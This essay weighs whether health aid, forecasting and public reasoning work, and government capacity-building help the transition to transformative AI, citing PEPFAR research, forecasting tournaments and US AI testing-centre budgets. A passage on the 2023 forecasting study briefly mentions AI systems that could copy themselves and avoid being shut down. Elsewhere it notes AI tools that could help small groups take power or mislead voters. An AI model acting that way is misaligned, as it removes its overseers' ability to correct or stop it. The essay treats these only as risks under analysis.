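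Toby Ord objected that showing these effects are good is far from showing they are large. He also thought that attempts to raise economic growth in poor countries had been the main failure in the history of aid, while attempts to improve health had succeeded. Karnofsky considered the evidence on growth inconclusive. He said he had meant only that comparisons between causes are less clear than they look.

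### Broad and targeted work

In his dissertation, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), Beckstead drew a related distinction between targeted work, which aims at a specific challenge humanity will face, and broad work, which makes people better able to deal with whatever comes. The EA Forum's *Broad vs. narrow interventions* quotes his example of someone in 1500 who reads about telephones in a novel and wants people to have them one day. Drafting designs would be useless, because nobody knew the physics. This person would be more likely to help by becoming a teacher or defending science against its enemies.

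The same article distinguishes the number of steps between a project and its goal from the number of paths. Bed nets are a narrow way to save lives, with few steps and one path, but a very broad way to improve the AI transition, with many steps and many possible paths, none well understood.

Ord gave two replies to the historical argument. The first is that most of today's existential risk comes from technologies developed since the mid-twentieth century, so people can now target particular dangers as nobody could in 1500. The second is that broad work receives tens of thousands of times more money than targeted work, so an extra dollar should do more good in targeted work. Both replies seem right for AI, since a donor in 2026 can name the companies, the systems and many of the draft laws.

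Beckstead doubted that nets would often be the best way to achieve some other goal. If the goal were better disease surveillance, he expected a few randomly chosen proposals from people working on surveillance to do more than nets would. He found nets more plausible as a route to a goal as vague as making the future go better. The case for global health work as a way to improve the AI transition is therefore weakest when its supporters specify exactly what they want to happen with AI.

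### From health to stable states

Hinchcliffe has proposed one route, in which better health gives governments more room to negotiate because healthier people may earn more and have less reason to riot. The best evidence on the early steps of this route comes from HIV programmes in Africa, above all the President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief (PEPFAR), which the United States launched in 2003. *Analysis of maternal and child health spillover effects in PEPFAR countries* reports that PEPFAR has cost more than $100 billion and that officials credit it with saving 25 million lives.

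Treatment probably helped people work. Brookings' *PEPFAR funding associated with an increase in employment among males* compares ten African countries that received a lot of PEPFAR money with eleven that received little or none. Male employment rose by 13% relative to the comparison group. KFF's *Assessing PEPFAR’s Impact* notes that researchers found no such rise for women.

Early claims that health aid increases political stability were poorly supported. BPC Action's *The Case for Strategic Health Diplomacy* reports that political instability and violence fell by 40% in PEPFAR countries in sub-Saharan Africa, compared with 3% in others. When two former Senate leaders repeated the figure, Greenberg (2016), in *Do U.S. global AIDS dollars build stability, less violence*, rated the claim "Mostly False". The US government hadn't chosen the countries at random, leaving out Malawi, where HIV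 was common, and including Nigeria and Ethiopia, where it was rarer but American interests were strong. Governance in the region had also been improving before PEPFAR started.

Another reason for doubt is that many people predicted around 2000 that AIDS would wreck African armies and states, and it didn't, as The Cairo Review's *Governing a World with HIV and Aids* recounts. Since no collapse was coming, treatment can't have prevented one, though it might still have reduced lesser unrest.

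*Medication against conflict* (Berlanda, Cervellati and colleagues, 2024) tested that possibility with a much better design. HIV drugs became cheap worldwide in the early 2000s, for reasons unrelated to politics in any one African country. If treatment reduces unrest, unrest should have fallen most, relative to trend, where HIV had been most common in 2001, and it did across 50 countries from 1990 to 2017. The paper estimates that treatment reduced riots, strikes, protests and similar events by about 10%, and it found no effect on civil war.

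Their survey data suggest why. As treatment spread, people trusted parliament and local government more, and they approved more of how the government handled HIV, basic health care and the economy. Approval of education policy didn't rise, so people weren't simply feeling better about everything. The estimates could still be misleading if something else that affected the high-HIV countries changed along with drug prices, but comparisons between regions of the same country gave similar results.

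Earlier research had found the opposite for twentieth-century health improvements, which seemed to increase conflict by making populations grow faster. The same team re-examined this in *Health interventions do not cause Malthusian conflict dynamics* (2026). HIV treatment did make African populations grow, but armed conflict didn't increase and social violence fell.

The closure of the US Agency for International Development (USAID) in 2025 provided another test. *Sudden USAID Cuts Fueled Rising Conflict Across Africa, New Study Finds* (Harris Public Policy, 2026) reports that, in a comparison of 870 African regions, conflict events rose by about 12.3% where USAID had spent the most. *Do aid cuts fuel violent conflict in Africa* (The Conversation, 2026), by the same researchers, adds that the probability of conflict in those places rose by 3.1 percentage points, or 6.5%.

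Zia Mehrabi, a food-security researcher who reanalysed the data, remained unconvinced, objecting in Grist's *Trump gutted USAID. Hunger and violence followed* that ten months is too short a period and that Washington cut other funding at the same time. The study also covers all USAID spending, not just health, and includes a warning that suddenly removing aid isn't the reverse of adding it. Dominic Rohner and Uwe Sunde co-wrote this study and both papers on HIV treatment, so the three sets of results aren't fully independent.

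Even if every estimate is right, one donor's share of the effect is tiny. PEPFAR was only one of the funders that helped spread treatment. If $100 billion bought the whole 10% reduction and the effect were proportional, $100 million would prevent about one in 10,000 riots, strikes and protests.

Fewer protests aren't always a good sign, either. Greenberg quotes the political scientist Carl LeVan on Uganda, where violence fell while democracy arguably declined, and where the president used his leadership on HIV to make donors somewhat more tolerant of how he ruled. A government like that might use AI to watch its critics.

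The weakest step in the argument is from political stability to the AI transition. There appears to be no study of whether calmer politics in countries that receive health aid affects how anyone builds or governs advanced AI. The companies that matter most are in the United States and China, and it is hard to say what they would do differently if a country such as Zambia had less unrest.

### From health aid to goodwill

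Health aid might also improve foreign opinion of the donor country, which could make it easier for the donor to win support for an agreement on AI. There is good evidence that aid improves opinion of the donor. Comparing countries that get more aid with those that get less isn't enough to show this, because donors may give more to countries that already like them or to critics they want to win over. *Doing Well by Doing Good* (Goldsmith, Horiuchi and Wood, 2014) avoids this problem by using the severity of each country's HIV epidemic to predict how much PEPFAR money it would receive. The method works if HIV doesn't affect opinion of the United States in any other way.

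Research has found that PEPFAR substantially improved public opinion of the United States. In Good Authority's *Ending U.S. foreign aid hurts far more than aid programs* (2025), the political scientist Matthew Winters writes that doubling PEPFAR aid leads to a 20% improvement in the ratio of people who approve of the United States to those who disapprove. If 60% of people with an opinion approved before the increase, about 64% would approve afterwards.

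A larger study used 258 surveys in 45 countries, with more than 260,000 respondents. Stanford Health Policy's *Foreign Health Aid Bolsters America's 'Soft Power'* reports that each extra $100 million of health aid was associated with a rise of nearly six percentage points in the chance that someone held a "very favorable" view of the United States. Aid for governance, infrastructure, humanitarian relief and the military showed no such pattern. This is a correlation, so friendlier countries may have attracted more health aid. *The Case for Strategic Health Diplomacy* makes a much weaker comparison between 68% approval of US leadership in PEPFAR countries and a world average of 46%, since those countries may have liked the United States anyway.

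The argument is weakest where it assumes that people who like a country will support what it wants. When Winters and colleagues told people in Bangladesh that America helped to fund a network of local clinics, their opinion of America improved, but they became no more willing to support pro-American policies. Goldsmith and Horiuchi had earlier found that favourable opinion helps America win cooperation on issues that foreign publics care about, but AI rules may not be one of those issues. The Heritage Foundation's *The PEPFAR Industry Has Launched a Hysterical Campaign Against Accountability*, a polemic against the programme's defenders, notes that Mozambique, Tanzania and South Africa are among PEPFAR's top four recipients and have all drawn close to China. That doesn't show that PEPFAR failed to influence them, since they might have drawn even closer without it.

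Goodwill may also disappear before anyone needs it. One study found that four years after an earthquake in Pakistan, people living near the fault line, who were more likely to have received foreign help, still trusted foreigners more than those farther away. But the United States has since cut aid by more than 75% in each of the 16 countries covered in Pew Research Center's *What do people in middle-income countries think about cuts to U.S. humanitarian* (2026). About a third of Kenyans expected the end of most American humanitarian programmes to do mostly harm, and 42% weren't sure what the effect would be.

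A private donor has even less reason to rely on this route. Devpolicy's *Doing well by doing good* (2014) lists four conditions for aid to improve a donor's image: it must be targeted, sustained, effective and visible. PEPFAR deliberately put America's name on its work, but a charity's bed nets don't carry a government's brand. Even where goodwill gives a government more influence over AI rules, whether that helps depends on which rules the government wants.

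### From stronger countries to a wider say

The remaining route is that healthier countries grow richer, and richer countries get more say in how the world governs AI. Including more countries might stop a few governments or companies from writing rules that suit only themselves, but it might also make agreement slower.

Evidence for this route is missing from almost the first step, and a rough calculation suggests the effect would be small. Suppose a country produces 0.1% of the world's output, and better health adds a full percentage point to its growth every year for 15 years (both figures are invented, and the second is generous). Its economy would end up about 16% larger than otherwise, but its share of world output would still be less than 0.12%. That increase is unlikely to win it a place in negotiations. A donor who wants poorer countries to have more influence could pay for their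 negotiators and technical advisers instead, and would see results sooner.

### What a funder would do differently

Health funders who took transition value seriously ought to make different grants. Karnofsky wrote in 2013 that it is especially valuable to help people who are well placed to help others. For AI, that would mean favouring countries with some influence over chips, standards or treaties. It would also mean treating sick adults before protecting infants, because a nurse or civil servant who recovers can contribute next year. Since trust in government seems to be part of how HIV treatment reduced unrest, funders might work through public clinics rather than set up a parallel service.

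Each change has a drawback. Beckstead suggested that the people who contribute most to general progress are often the hardest to help. If moving a $10 million grant to a more influential country raised the cost of saving a life from $5,000 to $10,000, the grant would save 1,000 fewer people. To make up for those lives by reducing the risk of human extinction, the move would have to lower that risk by one in eight million. Some donors would refuse the trade however much it lowered the risk, because they object to treating health as a means to another end.

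Governments have chosen health programmes for indirect reasons before. Nigeria and Ethiopia got into PEPFAR ahead of Malawi partly for the sake of American security. For the same purpose, *The Case for Strategic Health Diplomacy* proposes "the strategic value of stricken areas" as an explicit criterion, alongside how common and how treatable a disease is.

No major health funder appears to choose countries or diseases by their effect on the AI transition. Even Coefficient Giving let AI affect only the timing of its health grants. Funders may never have considered the idea, or they may have judged the effect too small and uncertain to justify saving fewer lives.

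### The short payback of bed nets

The case for buying malaria nets doesn't depend on any of these routes, because nets deliver their benefit within about three years. If AI led to a perfect malaria vaccine that reached every village two years after the nets did, the nets would still have delivered about two-thirds of their benefit. Slower work, such as rebuilding a country's health ministry, could lose more. That is a problem for anyone who wants health work to influence AI, because slow, institutional work looks most likely to do so.

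Saving a child's life starts to do good right away, but most of the benefit comes over the following decades, so an AI catastrophe could still cut it short. Suppose a child saved in 2028 would normally live another 60 years, and there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone in 2038. The child's expected gain falls from 60 years to 55. If the chance is 50%, it falls to 35. A very pessimistic donor should therefore value each life saved somewhat less, but 35 years of life for about $5,000 is still a great deal of good, and it doesn't depend on the child affecting AI.

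## Better public reasoning before transformative AI

Work on epistemics, meaning how well people and institutions find out what is true and reason about it, helps the AI transition only if people act on their better beliefs. In this field, forecasters put probabilities on future events and later check their accuracy, fact-checkers correct false claims, and journalists uncover new information. Citizens' assemblies bring together randomly chosen members of the public to study an issue and advise on it. Programmers are now building AI tools to help with all of this.

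Supporters argue that governments, companies and voters will soon have to make unfamiliar decisions about AI, and that learning to reason better beforehand will help them decide better. MacAskill's *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* includes AI tools for reasoning and decision-making among its new causes. The argument works only if a given method improves people's judgment, decision-makers use it, and their better judgment changes what they do. This involves fewer steps than getting from training journalists to a safer AI law, but the evidence for it is still uneven.

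### Crowd-written notes on X

Some of the strongest evidence for a method of improving public reasoning comes from Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X. Users propose a short correction to a post and other users rate it. X displays the correction only if people with differing views find it helpful. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) tracked 40,078 posts with a proposed note from March to June 2023. X displayed a note on 6,757 of them, about 17%.

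Posts that receive a note may differ from posts that don't, so comparing the two groups directly could mislead. For each post with a note, the researchers therefore combined several posts without notes into an artificial post whose views, likes, replies and reposts closely matched the real post's until the note appeared. Any gap that opened afterwards should be the effect of the note. As a check, they repeated the analysis as if each note had appeared an hour earlier, and found no gap in that hour.

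In the 48 hours after a note appeared, posts with notes gained 46% fewer new reposts and 13.5% fewer new views than matched posts without notes. Counting from when the post first went up, the note cut reposts by only 11.6% and views by 5.5%, because about three-quarters of the reposting had happened before the note appeared, and faster notes had a larger effect.

This is good evidence that notes slow the spread of false claims. But Slaughter and colleagues didn't measure belief, and someone who decides not to repost a claim may still believe it. Users also need facts to write a note. They can show that a photograph is fake, but many of the hardest questions about AI concern things that haven't happened yet.

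### The persuasion tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether careful argument helps with such questions. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 169 participants. Some were experts on subjects such as AI, biological threats and nuclear weapons, and the others were superforecasters, who have excellent records on questions that resolve within about two years. They debated for four months and could earn money by persuading one another.

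The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster at 1%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The two groups were furthest apart on AI. AI experts gave a 3% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, and superforecasters gave 0.38%.

A gap of that size would change what the donor funds. In the earlier worked example, $100 million of civil-service reform would save 48,000 expected lives if the risk from AI is 3%, more than twice as many as bed nets would. If the risk is 0.38%, it would save only about 6,000.

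Debate hardly moved either group. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that participants were looking for evidence that confirmed their views, and felt freer to do so on distant questions, where nobody would soon prove them wrong. In support, it reports that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the far future but not about the next few years. Some participants instead blamed the format, which made them argue through slow comment threads. About half of the experts dropped out.

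The wording of the questions may matter too. When the institute asked members of the public for the odds of extinction instead of a percentage, their estimates were about a million times lower. One of its staff expected a smaller effect on experts and superforecasters, who are more used to such questions, but nobody had tested this.

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical. They spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking on video calls. The worried group's median estimate of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The worried group's small fall was partly a response to outside events, as three of the six members who lowered their estimates said they did so because officials and the public had started paying attention to AI after the release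 of GPT-4.

Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the result. They started from different assumptions. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually does, while the worried group thought of the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. The participants also looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and bring them closer together. One of the best was whether testers would find AI systems that could copy themselves and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer was expected to close only about a twentieth of the gap.

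These people had mostly made up their minds about AI, so a minister new to the subject might still learn something from structured debate. But the result counts against the hope that better discussion will produce agreement about AI risk in time to act on it.

### How the AI forecasts turned out

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the forecasts with what happened. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the AI progress that occurred.

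| Test of AI | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. A government relying on the superforecasters in 2022 would have given the Olympiad result a one-in-forty chance. Across all the questions, though, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both expected green technology to advance faster than it did. Individual forecasters did no better than simple rules that assumed either no change or a continuation of current trends. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, which supports asking many people rather than one adviser.

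People who did well on the short-run questions were just as worried about AI as people who did badly, so the scores don't settle who is right about extinction.

Forecasters have since revised their views. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that superforecasters surveyed about AI's likely impact by 2040 most often chose "technology of the century", such as electricity. Nine months earlier, their most common answer was "technology of the decade", such as credit cards. Participants also predicted how long a software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time a skilled person would need. The record was then 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May.

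### Whether anyone acts on forecasts

Even an accurate forecast is useful only if it changes a decision. Suppose a minister will require outside testing of new AI models if the chance of a serious accident is above 5%. A forecast that raises the minister's estimate from 4% to 6% would lead to the requirement, but one that lowers it from 30% to 20% would make no difference. One sceptic in the 2023 study thought a 1% chance of most of humanity dying called for the same policy response as a 25% chance. If so, the disagreement that took up so much of the participants' time matters to a donor comparing AI work with bed nets, but much less to a government deciding whether to regulate.

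Funders have begun to ask what their forecasting grants achieved. Coefficient Giving closed its Forecasting Fund on 30 March 2026, though it still makes important forecasting grants through other funds, including its transformative AI fund. Soon afterwards, a former top-ranked trader on the prediction market Manifold published *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*. The trader estimated that the effective altruism movement had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting, but knew of hardly any decision that a forecast had demonstrably improved. By comparison, the trader argued, animal charities could point to hens out of cages and malaria charities to lives saved.

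The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute replied that its work had informed AI companies' safety policies and that it had advised senior American security officials, but that most details were confidential. A representative of the Swift Centre, a forecasting group, said it was advising a British minister's team on a central policy. These replies are the closest the discussion comes to evidence that governments use forecasts, and both come from people who provide them. Neither person named a government decision that the forecasts had changed.

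The institute's best public example of a forecast changing a decision comes from the 2022 tournament. Participants predicted that most existing tests would soon be too easy for AI, and this helped persuade Coefficient Giving to invite proposals for better ones. However, the funder was already paying for forecasting and was unusually receptive to it.

A researcher at Founders Pledge, which advises donors, took a middle position. The researcher argued that paying for more precise forecasts is probably a waste, because no important institution would respond differently to a 63% forecast and a 65% one. But when the researcher investigated a grant to start a forecasting practice at a security think tank, nearly everyone interviewed valued the forecasts less than the work of producing them. Staff had to ask clear questions, bring disagreements into the open and record estimates they could revise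 later. On this view, donors should pay for institutions to acquire those habits. The researcher also thought it was too early to conclude that the earlier grants had failed.

Spending $100 million on forecasting would have to lower the chance of human extinction by 2.5 in a million to do as much expected good as spending $100 million on bed nets. Nobody in the debate could show whether it had. Forecasting also has direct value, since it may improve decisions about epidemics or medical research spending, but its supporters have few measured results there either.

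### Helping people race or persuade

Better reasoning helps people pursue their goals, which may not include a safe transition. A government that sees a forecast putting its rival two years from transformative AI may hurry to get there first, especially if it trusts the forecast. When the Swift Centre's representative mentioned working with leading AI companies, one reader replied that this was probably harmful because it supported dangerous acceleration. The representative couldn't give details but compared the work to testing models for dangerous behaviour. Another reader pointed out that many other AI safety projects work with these companies, so the objection isn't specific to forecasting.

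Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *AI Tools for Existential Security*, see similar dangers in AI tools that help people coordinate. Small groups could use them to take and keep power, or to make threats more credible. Similarly, an AI system that can explain a subject clearly to voters can also mislead them.

It therefore matters who gets the help. Everyone who sees a post can read the note displayed on it, but a private forecast gives an advantage to whoever commissioned it. A donor worried about racing could pay for forecasts for regulators and legislators, or insist on publication. A company that wants to race can read public forecasts too, but publication does let rivals see the same evidence. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt hope that AI forecasters with strong public records could help opposing sides agree on what to expect.

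### When AI does the forecasting

AI may soon let people do much of this work with little effort. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 several AI systems were statistically tied with superforecasters on its test. The comparison is imperfect because the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024. Some questions also come from prediction markets, and the systems are given the market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that no forecaster on the test, human or AI, had clearly beaten the market price it was given.

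A direct contest had a similar result. In a tournament that the forecasting platform Metaculus ran in early 2026, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the best AI systems by only 1.25 points, too little to rule out luck. The margin had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Nine of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system.

A donor who trains human forecasters today may therefore be paying for a skill that will soon cost almost nothing. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt accept that some current work will become obsolete, and advise leaving it until AI can do it cheaply. They would rather speed up useful tools. Companies will build most of these eventually, but donors might bring some forward by months or even years. Even a few months could matter if a protective tool then arrives before the danger it protects against. They estimate, based on judgment rather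 than a model, that about 30% of people working on existential risk should already be focusing on speeding up such tools.

Forethought, the research group that published their paper, has since described some of the tools it wants. *Design sketches* (2026) describes a future in which people could get a superforecaster's estimate as easily as they now search the web. *AI tools for collective epistemics* proposes notes on misleading content anywhere on the internet, in the hope that people would start to benefit from being honest. Getting the notes in front of readers may be harder than writing them. X could show its notes to everyone because it controls the site, but a separate tool would reach only people who installed it, and they may be the ones who need it least.

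The best reason to act before the tools are ready is that trust and habits take time to build. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt expect adoption to be the main obstacle for some tools, so they suggest building trusted brands and preparing important institutions to use them. A ministry that already records and checks its predictions could start using an AI forecaster at once, while one that has never done so would first have to learn to ask questions with checkable answers, possibly during a crisis.

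An AI system can build a good record on questions that resolve within months, but that record may lead people to trust it on long-run questions too. In the 2022 tournament, short-run accuracy was little help in deciding whose view of the long-run risk to believe. Officials could reasonably trust such a system's forecast of next year's chip exports and still have no good reason to accept its estimate of the risk of extinction by 2100.

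It is easier to find out whether officials would act on AI forecasts at all. One economist in the funding debate is planning a randomised trial of how forecasts affect decision-making. Donors could pay for a similar trial in government, giving AI forecasts to half of the willing offices and comparing their decisions with those of the rest. If both groups made similar decisions, cheaper or more accurate forecasts would probably not help.

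## State capacity as preparation for transformative AI

An official who trusts a good forecast still needs staff, money and legal power to act on it. State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its decisions, and the civil-service reform among the donor's four proposals is meant to increase it.

General state capacity is ordinary competence, such as hiring able people, buying equipment without years of delay, passing sensible budgets and administering programmes honestly. AI-specific capacity is narrower and includes staff who can test AI models, rules that make developers report dangers, and secure channels for sharing those reports. General reform has more direct value, but it improves the AI transition only if it makes the offices that will deal with advanced AI more competent.

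### The case for general capacity

In the July 2026 essay that set out plans for a new team at Coefficient Giving, Watney argues that capable institutions need the same things in every policy area. Whether it is approving drugs or responding to a cyberattack, an agency needs legal authority, flexible funding, technical talent and the ability to see a decision through. One of Watney's examples of incapacity directly concerns AI. The US government accidentally left a loophole in its chip export controls for months.

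Watney also argues that failure in one area can undo progress in others, and calls this an O-ring phenomenon, after the small seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. AI companies might want to coordinate on safety but hold back because competition law could forbid it. A scandal over the government's use of AI could for years discredit efforts to strengthen the state. Officials and AI companies will need to share classified information, but many of the best researchers were born abroad and have no quick way to get a security clearance.

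Some invented numbers show what follows from this. Suppose a government handles an AI emergency well only if it notices the danger (80%), has the authority to act (80%), has leaders who decide to act (20%) and has officials who can carry out the decision (80%). The chance of all four is

*0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.10.*

Perfect detection would raise the total only to 0.13, while leaders who acted 40% of the time would double it to 0.20. The O-ring argument therefore supports finding and strengthening the weakest link rather than improving every part of government at once.

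Watney's other main argument is about the bursts of lawmaking that follow crises, when hurried legislators use whatever ideas are available. Watney wants them to have proposals that are already tested and drafted in legal language, and staff who know whom to call. Otherwise they may choose a symbolic law or one that industry wrote for them. Watney also wants support from both parties, so that a new administration revises what it inherits instead of scrapping it. Drafting an AI bill is preparation specific to AI, but the relationships needed to pass it may come from work on other issues.

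### Preparing for AI in particular

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now and quickly build the ability to regulate well later. Both work at the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group. Their case has four assumptions:

1. Transformative AI may well arrive within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to govern it.
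3. A technology with such military importance will eventually need some government oversight.
4. Building the capacity to oversee it takes years.

Because of the fourth assumption, they would start before anyone knows which rules are right. Many of their measures would supply information. Developers would report safety results to a federal agency and publish the less sensitive parts. Winter and Bullock estimate that an earlier American proposal, since abandoned, would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months. The measures would also protect employees who warn the government about a serious danger, even when nobody has broken a law. Others include more testing, better protection against the theft of AI models, and a reserve of private-sector experts whom officials could call on in an emergency.

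They want rules that an agency can update. A 2024 California bill, which the governor vetoed, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and changing that threshold would have required a new law. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model from a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million.

Winter and Bullock argue that governments should spend almost without limit on such measures. Even if a measure has a 95% chance of being wasted, they reason, a 5% chance of helping with so important a transition would justify the cost a thousand times over. But this holds only if the remaining 5% is a chance of helping rather than doing harm, and a donor or treasury still has to ask whether the same money would reduce the danger more elsewhere. The argument is much stronger for a reporting rule that costs almost nothing than for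 an expensive programme.

*The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob, 2025), a paper for Forethought, argues that governments also need to use AI themselves. If companies use AI to work faster and regulators don't, officials may be unable to supervise them, and elected government will lose power to whoever has the better tools. In Vaintrob's figures, private job advertisements were four times as likely as public ones to involve AI. The Department of Defense accounted for 70–90% of federal AI contracts, so the civilian agencies that would regulate AI were among those using it least.

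Slow adoption now could also lead to reckless adoption later. After a crisis, agencies might install powerful systems without time to test them, and by then they might have fewer companies to buy from and less bargaining power. Vaintrob favours steps that make adoption faster and safer, such as hiring technical staff, simplifying procurement and repairing old computer systems. Most of these are ordinary administrative reforms, so they link general state capacity to AI more closely than anything in Watney's essay does.

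### What the American centre has to work with

Watney's figure of $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. IFP estimated the cost of the tasks that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan gave the centre in 2025. It allotted $24.6 million to developing tests and standards, $13.7 million to running the tests and following AI progress, $10.2 million to sharing findings and working with industry, and $3.5 million to bringing experts into government. Computing, contractors, managers and support staff account for most of the rest. IFP also estimated the cost of a "limited" centre that could run basic tests but would have to drop many secondary tasks.

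Actual funding is far lower. FedScoop (2026) reported that the White House science director, Michael Kratsios, told a House hearing in January that the centre could benefit from more resources. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), a House committee voted unanimously in June for a bill to give the centre a permanent basis in law. The sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the bill's funding level insufficient and proposed a higher one, then withdrew the proposal because nobody yet knew the right amount. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) sets out the president's budget request for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the centre's parent body.

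| Yearly amount | What it represents |
|---|---|
| $10 million | The most Congress appropriated for fiscal 2026 |
| About $15 million | The same plus a share of a two-year loan from a federal technology fund |
| $20 million | The House bill, for 2027 to 2032 |
| $26 million | IFP's limited centre |
| $27–28 million | The president's request for 2027 |
| $84 million | IFP's fully equipped centre |
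| $100 million | Obernolte's withdrawn proposal |

IFP puts the full cost of one technical employee at about $350,000 a year, so the American centre's $10 million would pay for at most 28, even if it bought nothing else. Britain's AI Security Institute says it has more than 100 technical staff, including people who led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its budget is about eight times the American centre's, and in October the British government promised it another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

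The American centre now has problems besides money. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, reports that the government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in. The centre, now renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. Two former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites an official who attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

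Watney blamed the lack of funding mainly on inertia and low political interest. That was reasonable in July, but it doesn't explain why the centre has no permanent head and has released no new public reports while the White House is taking a close interest in it. Some people hope the move will bring the centre more influence and money. Critics fear that officials will soften its findings to suit the AI industry.

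### Whether one kind produces the other

NIST's budget suggests that general funding produces little AI capacity by itself. Congress gave NIST's laboratory programmes about $844 million for 2026, and the centre's $10 million is 1.2% of that. If the centre's share stayed the same, Congress would have to add more than $6 billion a year to the laboratory budget to bring the centre to $84 million. NIST's leaders could reach that figure much more cheaply by moving existing money, since IFP estimates that about 70% of the main research account is flexible, but they would have to decide that AI testing mattered more than what that money pays for now.

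Politicians can also increase one kind of capacity while cutting the other. The 2027 budget request would more than double the centre's funding but cut NIST's laboratory programmes by about 14%, to $729 million. Government Executive's *Cuts hit CISA, NIST and IRS in Trump’s FY27 budget* (2026) describes the same pattern across the government, with more money for AI and less for cybersecurity and tax enforcement.

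Hiring is a better example of a shared building block. Civil-service pay rules and slow recruitment make it hard for any agency to compete for AI researchers, so reforming them would help the centre and other agencies too. But exempting one office is quicker. Britain made recruiting researchers from the leading AI companies a performance target for its institute without having to reform its whole civil service first. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a federally funded research centre that could recruit as companies do, because ordinary government offices can't.

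General capacity matters more once the experts have found something. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) describes a field evaluation of an AI system that helped a tax department detect fraud. (This Bullock is Justin, not the Charlie Bullock who wrote with Winter.) The system correctly identified fraudulent firms, and inspectors confirmed that the firms didn't exist. The department still followed up late and inconsistently, because it had no clear procedure for acting on such warnings.

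Something similar may have happened when Anthropic released Claude Mythos, which was unusually good at hacking. IFP reports that the White House hurriedly formed a task force, and that the agency responsible for defending critical infrastructure still had no access to the model weeks later. IFP offers this as a reason to fund the centre, but it also says that people had been warning of such abilities for more than a year. More testing would have given officials better information, but they had done little with the warnings they already had.

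A government can create a good AI testing office without being well run in general, but it probably needs well-run departments to act on what that office finds. For the donor, civil-service reform has a much clearer theory of change when it targets the departments that would handle an AI emergency than when it is spread across the whole government.

### The danger of a strong state

A government that is good at carrying out its decisions can also carry out bad ones effectively. Bullock, Hammond and Krier draw on Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's idea that free societies survive in a "narrow corridor" where the state and society are each strong enough to check the other. On one side is a despotic state that controls its people, and on the other is a state too weak to keep order or uphold rights. AI could push a country out of the corridor on either side. It could let officials watch everyone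 and replace civil servants who might have refused an unlawful order, or it could give companies and private groups so much power that the state can no longer govern them.

Supporters of state capacity can use this as part of a reply, since keeping the state weak has its own dangers. But a donor can't tell from it which side a particular country is closer to, and a reform that would be healthy in one country could be dangerous in another.

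Winter and Bullock reply by choosing measures that give officials little new power over citizens. Becoming very good at testing AI models, for example, does little to help an agency repress people. They leave wider emergency powers off their list and cite the US government's dispute with Anthropic as a warning. In their view, the government appears to have used powers meant for wartime and foreign enemies to punish an American company for its position in a contract negotiation. They would also bar officials from using AI systems that readily help with illegal orders.

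This reply works much better for AI-specific capacity than for general capacity. Hiring better staff for every ministry also strengthens the ministries that carry out surveillance. Vaintrob's proposal to standardise data across agencies would improve public services, but could also make it easier to build a file on each citizen. A donor who thinks civil-service reform is only slightly more likely to help than to harm might reasonably think a testing office has better odds of helping.

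But even a testing office can contribute to a race. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's duties include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments and ensuring American dominance of international standards. Gates and Szakal's slides justify the larger budget partly by America's "technological and marketplace dominance". Some of the extra money could therefore go towards resisting other countries' safety rules. Watney's view that funding the centre has essentially no downside is plausible for its testing, but harder to defend for its whole mandate.

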